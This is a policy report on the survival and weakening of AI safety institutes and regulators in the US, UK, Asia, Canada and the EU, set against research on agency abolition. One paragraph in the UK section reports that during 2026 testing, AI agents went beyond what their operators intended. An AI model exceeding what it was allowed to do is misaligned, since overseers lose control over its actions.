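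The institute may also contribute less to developers' own safety work than its British counterpart does. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found but none that the American one had. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers choose what to publish, and American findings may be classified or have gone to the companies privately. In 2025, OpenAI publicly credited the American testers with finding serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

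### Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than any human, but the order applies the phrase to AI in general.

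The institute therefore became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming changed much less than the first.

On the same day, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that he also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups.

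Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and three other officials help him lead it. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority. It can coordinate agencies while the president supports it, but it is no more secure than the institute.

The accord's promises at first had no deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, though a company that misses one faces no penalty. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

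Four weeks is very little time to find a good auditor. Irwin (2026) writes in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff a strong auditing system, and that training more may take longer than many people realize. She was writing about proposals that would guarantee auditors access to models and make them independent of both industry and government, whereas under the accord the companies hire the auditors themselves.

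An external auditor who works with a company all year may notice problems that a short government test before release would miss. But external auditors are a poor substitute for the institute, because a government tester does not depend on the company for its next contract and can compare rival companies' models on the same tests. The accord would be stronger if the institute checked the auditors' work, but as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did.

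### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters attributed this to The Information, which cited a White House official. The official said the move was due to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

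In the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been around April, when the White House forced Burns out, and it would explain how Cairncross came to give the institute orders in June. The October plan therefore seems to have extended an existing arrangement.

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The AP did not name the office, but this was probably the same change that The Information had described. One account came from inside the White House and the other from former officials, so it is fairly certain that staff were asked to do this, though no public order confirms it.

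Critics fear that political staff will influence findings on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or tone them down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. There is precedent for the concern, since White House staff edited the privacy board's first report.

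Others think the move could help the institute by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. A small unit deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, as Amazon's approach to Bessent suggests. The British institute also has close links to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thought the institute had more influence across government than the American one.

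The evidence so far better supports the critics' concern, though both readings are plausible. White House officials removed a director because of where he had worked and told the institute to stop publishing. There is no public evidence that they have changed a test result, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if they did.

There is less evidence of the benefits. The institute's budget was still about $10 million a year in November, and it had no permanent director to argue for more. It may have gained influence in private, for instance by persuading a company to fix a model before release. The administration could show this without revealing dangerous details by publishing which models the institute had tested and whether the developers had fixed the problems it found.

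The informality of the arrangement is itself a problem. The institute still officially answers to the head of NIST and to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, so if the White House blocks a report, Congress may question Lutnick about a decision someone else made. A formal transfer would at least make clear who was responsible.

### Converted, then partly hollowed out

The change of June 2025 still fits "converted", one of the six outcomes defined at the start. The conversion was fairly mild because the staff kept their main methods and voluntary agreements.

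The institute has also been weakened since June 2026. Most of its public reporting has stopped, and it has no permanent director. Other agencies have taken charge of designing the classified tests, and the White House has sought direct control over the institute's senior staff. The pause on reports was supposed to last while the administration carried out the June order, but the institute had not resumed regular publication by November, three months after the administration finalized the testing framework. In late November its home page still featured the July evaluation of GLM-5.2 as news.

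The AI institute has been only partly hollowed out. It still has staff, money and a role in testing models before release, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board lost every member and stopped its investigation. NIST is also still taking comments on the draft guidance on measuring uplift, so even the institute's public work has not stopped entirely.

The first renaming drew much attention because Lutnick announced it and dropped the word "safety". Later decisions about publications and reporting lines weakened the institute more as a public source of information, and the public learned of them mainly from anonymous officials.

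## How have AI oversight bodies outside the US federal government fared?

Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada each have an AI safety institute, and the European Union's AI Office regulates the most capable models. All five bodies began work between November 2023 and November 2024, and none has since closed. Canada and California also tried to create AI regulators in those years, but both failed.

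### Britain: three names in seven months

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the UK institute in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The chair of a parliamentary committee complained to ministers about the "continual name changes", according to a parliamentary transcript.

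None of this required a statute. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told another hearing that every government would have to legislate on AI eventually, but that hers did not want to rush and get it wrong (UK Parliament). Skipping legislation let the institute open within months. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*).

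It also meant that developers could refuse to cooperate. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get this access from some developers. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

### Labour's promise of a statute

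Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It kept the institute and went further than the Conservatives had. In its reply to the MPs' report, the government said it would place the institute on a "statutory footing" and soon consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

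A statutory footing means that an act of Parliament establishes a body and sets out its duties, so ministers can't close it without going back to Parliament. The promise's stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the resulting law might have made the institute permanent without giving it the power to demand models from them.

The UK government began drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. But ministers soon stopped talking about the AI Security Institute's legal status. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That policy is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it leaves unclear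 who should oversee a general-purpose model before its release. One likely reason for the retreat is that, after President Trump returned to office, Britain did not want to regulate American companies more strictly than Washington did.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow, although Anthropic makes some of the models the institute tests.

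The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the change as a turn toward military and intelligence work. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it objected mainly to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the British and American renamings as part of the same trend away from safety in official language.

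The British renaming changed less than the American one. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament the same month still warned that danger might not come only from people misusing AI. In October 2025, a government minister listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lutnick told the American institute to campaign against other countries' regulations, but nobody gave the British institute that instruction.

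### A new prime minister and a new department

Andy Burnham replaced his Labour colleague Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Within days he abolished the technology department, which had housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy. A new AI Taskforce would sit alongside the institute at the center of government.

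Experts were divided over Burnham's reorganization (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned a new home (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The institute had been assigned one immediately, so it was evidently a priority. But Burnham moved it without a vote in Parliament, and a later prime minister could move it again the same way.

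The institute's leadership has been fairly stable under governments of different parties. Its director in September 2026, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. At the end of that month, Jade Leung gave up her full-time roles as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

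The institute, which advises others on AI security, also survived an embarrassment over its own tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended during testing or development. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had stopped the tests, investigated and published its findings (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). He said that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but he defended the institute and announced tighter controls on its tests.

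Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete in September to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. The reorganization may explain the delay, but the institute also has no legal duty to report to MPs because it has no statutory basis.

### Seventeen days without new models

The most serious threat to the institute's work came from Washington. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026)). On October 12, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government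 (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

The White House's request may not be the whole explanation, because this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Either way, the institute lost access to the models it most needed to test, even though it had kept its staff, funding and government support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on testing before release, help build a British AI auditing industry, and do more research on subjects such as verifying developers' claims. These changes would make the institute more useful the next time it loses access, but private auditors would also need developers to give them access.

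### Where the promise stands

The institute still has no basis in statute. Narayan did not mention one in a statement to Parliament in September. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers could not agree on how far the rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

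In October the government did propose new powers, by adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) said the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This could go well beyond the original promise, because it would replace voluntary access with a legal power. But giving the government this power would not establish the institute in law, and ministers could use the power through the institute or give the work to someone else.

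In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps in the voluntary system in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the missing powers over access and releases, the lack of any duty to report incidents, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

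The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more doubtful about legislation. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that in December he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away. He is right that a British law could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States. But Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies might then launch their models there late, or the White House might object again.

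### Institutes with hosts of their own

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously. The act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute by name, which no British or American law does. However, it says that the science minister *may* operate one. Closing the institute would therefore not obviously break the law, although it would be more conspicuous than closing a unit that no statute mentions. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to investigate and fine companies.

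South Korea's institute has survived more political turmoil than any other. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law a week after it opened, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election that June. His government kept the institute and brought the act into force on schedule, though it promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

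Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity and software. The institute writes guidance on testing and has no power over companies. It continued under two new prime ministers, Shigeru Ishiba in 2024 and Sanae Takaichi in 2025, but both led the same party as the prime minister who founded it.

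Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The institute belongs to the federal industry department and does much of its research through two established organizations, the National Research Council and the research institute CIFAR. It continued after Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, but both men are Liberals, so it has not been through a change of governing party either.

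### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office sits in the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, much as a US cabinet secretary can set up a unit. The EU then passed the AI Act, which gave the Commission legal duties to carry out through the office.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act covers more models than any US state law, according to CSIS, and a wider set of harms, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

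The office is therefore a regulator as well as an evaluator. Its duties are harder to remove than those of the other bodies, because the European Parliament and the member governments must agree to any amendment of the act. But the office is not independent, because its staff work for the Commission, which also wants Europe to catch up in AI and could decide to use the powers sparingly. The powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

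### The network changes its name too

These bodies cooperate through a network originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members. A country could join without having an institute. Australia was a founding member but did not announce its own until a year later.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name made membership easier for the United States, whose own institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. It also fairly described the work, since the members had mainly been running joint tests and comparing methods. The network has no power over its members, and it could not preserve its coordinator's access to American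 models in September 2026.

### Regulators that never opened

Canada's institute outlasted the same government's proposal for a more powerful body. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The bill provided for an AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce rules on "high-impact" AI systems.

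Canada's proposed AI commissioner would have lacked independence, according to critics, because the industry minister would have chosen a senior official from the minister's own department, which also promotes the AI industry. The bill to create the position died in committee when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament on January 6, 2025, so Parliament never voted the commissioner down. Evan Solomon, the AI minister under Carney, later said he would not bring the act back in its old form and would put less emphasis on regulation.

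The government could announce an institute quickly, but it needed a law to create the commissioner. The bill containing that provision was large and disputed, which left two and a half years in which the bill could fail.

California came closer to creating an oversight body. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. Early versions would also have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee those developers. In August 2024 legislators removed the division to meet objections from industry but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing state agency. The board would have approved rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them.

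Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The board was not his main objection, but like the Canadian commissioner, it was never created because the bill containing it failed.

### How California and New York assigned the work instead

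Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without a new regulator. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law gives the jobs of the abandoned board to existing offices:

- The Office of Emergency Services, which handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports.
- The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
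- The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions.

This made the law easier to pass and leaves no small AI agency for a later governor to close. But none of the three bodies tests models. If a company reports that it has contained a problem, the emergency office has no laboratory to check the claim.

New York went further than California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that put a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules, and large developers must file information with it about their ownership and business, which California's SB 53 does not require, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect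 on January 1, 2027, so the office has almost no record to judge.

CSIS found that drafts of both states' laws required third-party checks, but the versions the governors signed did not. Both laws rely instead on companies' own accounts of their models, a weakness that evaluation institutes exist to correct. A 2026 Illinois law does require independent audits.

### What a three-year record can show

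The oldest of these bodies is about three years old. The Office of Technology Assessment was about that age in 1975, twenty years before Congress closed it. The record so far shows that a government can build a capable testing team without a statute, and that a new party will sometimes keep its predecessor's institute, but three years is too short to show which legal design lasts.

Outside the US, only the British and South Korean institutes have been through a change of governing party. In both cases the incoming party had supported more AI regulation, so neither institute had to survive a hostile government. Only the US institute has come under an administration openly critical of its original purpose, and that administration converted it. South Korea's is the only one of the four institutes with a place in statute, but nobody is known to have tried to close it, so its survival is weak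 evidence that the statute protects it.

| Body | Legal basis | Host | Powers | Name or mission | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | Technology department, then Cabinet Office from July 2026 | Tests models by agreement | "Safety" became "Security" in 2025 | Survived one change of party and a later change of prime minister; no statutory footing |
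| South Korean institute | Opened 2024; the AI Basic Act says the minister may operate it | Public research laboratory | Research and testing; the ministry enforces | Kept under the new act | Survived one change of party |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, then the AI Act | European Commission | Demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines, through the Commission | Gained enforcement duties | Enforcement powers began August 2026 |
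| Japanese institute | Government decision, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Voluntary guidance and testing | No major change | Survived two changes of prime minister, none of party |
| Canadian institute | Government decision, 2024 | Industry department | Research and testing | No major change | Survived one change of prime minister, none of party |
| New York office | RAISE Act, signed 2025 | Department of Financial Services | Write rules, collect filings and incident reports | New | Law takes effect January 2027 |
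| Canadian AI and Data Commissioner | Bill C-27, 2022 | Industry department | Help the minister enforce AI rules | None | Never created; the bill died January 2025 |
| California Board of Frontier Models | SB 1047, 2024 | Government Operations Agency | Approve rules on covered models and audits | Replaced the proposed Frontier Model Division | Never created; Newsom vetoed the bill September 2024 |

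## How often are agencies abolished, and does a change of party explain it?

The AI institutes are too young to show how long such bodies usually last. Political scientists have tracked hundreds of older public bodies, but their results seem contradictory at first. In one count, 85 percent of US federal agencies lasted fifty years. In another, most agencies founded after the Second World War had closed by 1997.

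### A yearly risk of closing

Herbert Kaufman made the first count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 agencies that existed in federal cabinet departments in 1923, he found that 148 still existed in 1973. He generally counted an agency as surviving if it had continued without a break as a separate unit, even if its name or duties had changed.

To compare counts that cover different lengths of time, researchers use a hazard rate, the chance that a body that has survived so far will close in the coming year. Kaufman's figures imply a very low one. If every agency faces the same yearly risk, h, then the share still alive after fifty years is (1 − h) to the power of fifty:

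> (1 − h)^50 = 148 ÷ 175 = 0.846, so h = 0.0033, or about 0.33 percent a year

A rougher calculation gives the same answer. Over fifty years, 27 of Kaufman's agencies closed, and on average about 160 existed at any time, so each had about a 1 in 300 chance of closing in a given year.

### Why a later count found so many more closures

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 (59 percent) had closed. The article prints 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. The 426 agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the risk of closure averaged about 3.8 percent a year, more than eleven times the rate in Kaufman's sample. At that rate, only about 25 of Kaufman's 175 agencies would have lasted the fifty years.

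Both counts can be right, because they started with different agencies. Many of Kaufman's agencies had already survived their early years by 1923. His 1973 list added 246 newer ones but left out any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed each agency from its first year, so his count included short-lived ones.

Kaufman's method could miss many agencies, as the New Deal shows. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half were gone within 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman would have missed every one that closed before 1973. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

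The two studies also cover different periods. Congress was more likely to create agencies by statute before 1933, and Lewis found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The agencies Kaufman studied may therefore have been safer from the start.

The last difference is the definition of death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Just renaming an agency or moving it whole to another department did not count. Even so, Lewis probably counted as dead some reorganized agencies that Kaufman would have counted as survivors. Kuipers and colleagues, quoted in Libgober (2023), compare researchers in this field to doctors at an autopsy, where some disagree on the cause of death and another "claims the patient has not died at all".

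High closure rates appear in more than one dataset. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rates in the US federal government. Glor had expected private firms to have the highest rates.

### Young bodies are more exposed

An older theory held that an agency is weakest just after its creation and grows safer as it gains clients and allies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested this on 395 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of abolition starts low, rises to a peak and then falls.

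Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned whether it is failing or ignoring their wishes. The delay may also occur because the coalition that created the agency takes a few years to lose power. The pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis accounted for changes of party, but they concede that a mixture of fading early support and new allies could also produce it.

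The timing of the peak is uncertain. The article gives it as five years in the abstract but twelve in the conclusion, and one of its tests could not distinguish year two from year five. The British and American AI institutes, both founded in 2023, are now entering this range.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, found a similar pattern in federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programs in their data had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending in each year of their first decade. After about ten years, programs became harder to change, partly because interest groups and officials had had time to build support for them, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

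A program can continue after its agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board inside the Transportation Department to carry on the remaining work. Closing an agency therefore often saves little money. Carpenter and Lewis found that closures were less common when the federal deficit was large, although politicians usually justify closures as savings.

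### Two British studies that seem to disagree

Public bodies in Britain should in theory be vulnerable to abolition, because a government with a majority in Parliament faces no separate president or strong second chamber that could protect them. Two studies tested whether new governments abolish bodies their predecessors created.

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues) examined executive agencies, which deliver services under a minister's department, from 1989 to 2012. It found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and their replacements performed no better.

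*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) covers 723 bodies designed to work at a distance from ministers, such as regulators and expert committees, between 1985 and 2008. A change of party had no effect on their risk of being abolished. Regulators whose job was to reassure investors or the public lasted longer than other bodies. Closures were more common under right-wing governments and when public debt was high.

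The two results are compatible. A new minister may want to make visible changes whatever the previous minister's party, and governments have more reason to leave a regulator alone if its independence makes their promises believable. The second study was also a limited test of partisanship, because the governing party changed only once in the years it covered, in 1997.

| Study | Bodies and period | What counted as death | Main result |
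|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies, 1923 to 1973 | Loss of continuous existence as a unit | 27 died (15 percent) |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946 to 1997 | Elimination, or a new name, location and functions together | 251 died (59 percent); party change raised the risk |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 395 of the same agencies | Same | 227 died; the risk rose, then fell with age |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, to 2007 | Abolition, merger or split | 47 died (75 percent) |
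| Berry, Burden and Howell | US domestic programs created 1971 to 2003 | A program ended; they also studied major changes | The first decade was the riskiest |
| James and colleagues | UK executive agencies, 1989 to 2012 | Termination, even if a replacement followed | Ministers closed their predecessors' agencies |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies, 1985 to 2008 | Abolition, merger, split or replacement | Party change had no effect |

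### How much a change of party matters

The partisan explanation is that people who opposed an agency's creation try to close it once they gain power. To test this, Lewis compared the parties that controlled the House and the presidency in each year with those in control when the agency began.

A president from the other party raised the yearly risk of closure by about two-thirds. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, presumably because the agency's defenders then controlled neither. The risk rose most, by 236 percent, when one party had controlled both at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. A change of House majority alone had no clear effect.

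These are large increases in a fairly small risk. Suppose an agency normally has a 4 percent chance of closing each year. An increase of 236 percent, which applies in the worst political conditions Lewis measured, raises that to about 13 percent. Over the two years between congressional elections, the agency's chance of closing rises from about 8 percent to 25 percent, so it would still probably survive until the next election.

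The New Deal bodies show that many agencies close without any change of party, for instance because an emergency has ended. Boin and colleagues found that 83 percent of those that died did so while Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Ronald Reagan, who promised to cut back the bureaucracy, did not abolish any of them. This does not show that the bodies were more likely to be abolished in any given year under Democrats, because Democrats controlled both branches until 1947, while most of the bodies were young, and 11 of the 63 had begun with an expiry date.

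Party can also matter regardless of who created the agency. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk of abolition under Republicans, perhaps because Republicans prefer a smaller government. This fits the British finding about right-wing governments, which may also close bodies because they want fewer of them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The timing of this closure fits the partisan explanation, since the office lost its funding in the first year since its creation that Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Carpenter and Lewis say many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, which they considered outside its original job, and that this had caused it no trouble while Democrats were in charge.

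But on the other measures in these studies, the office should have been fairly safe. It was 23 years old and established by statute, the government was divided between the parties, and the deficit was large. Divided government helped little because the office worked for Congress and had no natural defender in the White House.

The case also shows a weakness in how Lewis measured hostility. Nixon, a Republican, was president when the technology office began, so Lewis counted Clinton as unfriendly to it simply because he was a Democrat, though there is no sign that Clinton wanted to close the office.

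Republicans had other scientific targets that year, and they make a useful comparison. Lewis describes a plan to close three agencies in the Interior Department:

- The National Biological Service, which Clinton's interior secretary had created only two years earlier, lost its independence, and most of its staff moved to the Geological Survey.
- The Bureau of Mines closed within months, at a cost of more than 1,200 jobs. It dated from 1910, when Republicans had controlled both Congress and the presidency.
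- The Geological Survey, founded in 1879, survived.

The Biological Service fits the partisan explanation well because it was young and an opponent had created it, but the Bureau of Mines was old, and the party that closed it had also founded it. A change of party gave Republicans the chance to close all of these agencies, but it can't explain why they closed some and spared others.

### The AI institutes in Washington and London

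The US institute was in a weak position when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. It was only 14 months old, no statute established it, a Democratic administration had created it, and Republicans now controlled both the presidency and Congress. If hostility from a new governing party usually led to such bodies being closed, we would expect this one to have closed.

The institute survived, though with a new name and mission. That does not disprove the partisan explanation, because even a high-risk agency will usually last two years. But the institute had supporters in the party that might have closed it. The proposal to write it into statute builds on the work of a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who took up the proposal, said in early 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a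 brand-new agency, according to MeriTalk. He thought the institute had kept many of its functions under both administrations.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supported a statute, but he wanted the institute to concentrate on technical standards, so he was partly supporting a different institute from the one Biden's officials had built. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August 2026 that the institute published too little, but he did not object to its existence. Both parties wanted some kind of testing body but disagreed about its purpose.

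Britain is a weaker test, because the Labour government that inherited the institute in July 2024 wanted to strengthen it. James and colleagues' finding about ambitious ministers fits the British institute better than a purely partisan explanation does, because politicians renamed or moved it even when the governing party had not changed. No politician is known to have tried to close it.

Campaigns for a US privacy agency failed under both parties. This is stronger evidence against partisanship as an explanation, because the theory that parties abolish their opponents' agencies cannot explain why neither party created one.

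### A new party may prefer to change the body

By changing a body's purpose instead of closing it, a new government can keep the trained staff and any work it still needs. It also avoids the cost of a closure and the blame if something goes wrong. When the Trump administration changed the US institute's purpose, it stopped work it disliked and gained a team that could evaluate Chinese models.

Something similar happened to Britain's Food Standards Agency, which a Labour government set up after a series of food scares. Greasley and Hanretty write that the Conservative-Liberal Democrat government that took office in 2010 reportedly considered abolishing it. The government kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labeling, where the agency had argued against retailers' interests, and for checking that food was what sellers said it was. After horse meat turned up in meals sold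 as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. The American health research agency likewise survived the Republican victory of 1994 but stopped writing guidelines for doctors.

These cases suggest that conversion is more common than closure after a change of party, but the large datasets cannot confirm this because their definitions count many conversions as either survival or abolition. Under Lewis's rules, the US institute still exists, because it remains in NIST despite its new name and changed duties. It might have counted as abolished if the White House had taken over the whole institute in October 2026, rather than just three of its officials. Greasley and Hanretty set a lower bar for abolition. They argue that even a new name can destroy the reputation a body has built, and by that reasoning the 2023 institute ceased to exist in June 2025.

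Lewis accepts that the death rate could be even higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed beyond recognition. A change of mission may matter more to an AI developer or a member of the public than whether the agency technically survived.

### Why survivors belong in the comparison

People tend to think government programs last forever because they notice the ones that did, such as Social Security, and forget the ones that closed, as Patashnik told the Niskanen Center. Studying only failures creates the opposite problem. Here is an invented example:

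Nine of the ten oversight bodies that closed had been through a change of party, and so had nine of ten others that survived.

Nearly every body went through a change of party, and the survivors show that it made no difference. Someone who looked only at the closures would blame the change. This mistake is a realistic danger, since the agencies Lewis studied spent about 46 percent of their years under a president from a different party than the president in office when they began. The Office of Technology Assessment survived six years of a Republican Senate in the 1980s before a Republican Congress closed it.

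The best comparisons are between bodies that faced the same new government. The US institute and the Cyber Safety Review Board both began under Biden without their own statutes and were inside cabinet departments when Trump returned. The institute kept its staff and its testing work, while the board lost all its members on the first day. Both went through the same change of party, so that cannot explain the difference.

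The published closure rates are also a poor guide to the AI institutes' chances. None of these datasets includes bodies that never opened, such as the US privacy agency. Lewis left out offices too small for the government's official manual and purely advisory bodies, which would exclude the Cyber Safety Review Board. A unit of a few dozen people inside NIST could lose its director, its publications and most of its duties without being counted as a closure, because the data list only NIST itself.

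## Who opposes and who defends these bodies, and does industry capture explain the result?

A change of party can endanger an oversight body, but it does not show who wants the body gone. The obvious candidates are the companies the body oversees. An industry can block a body's creation, weaken its mandate, or steer it once it exists. Critics often call all three "capture", but each needs separate evidence.

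### Where the idea of capture comes from

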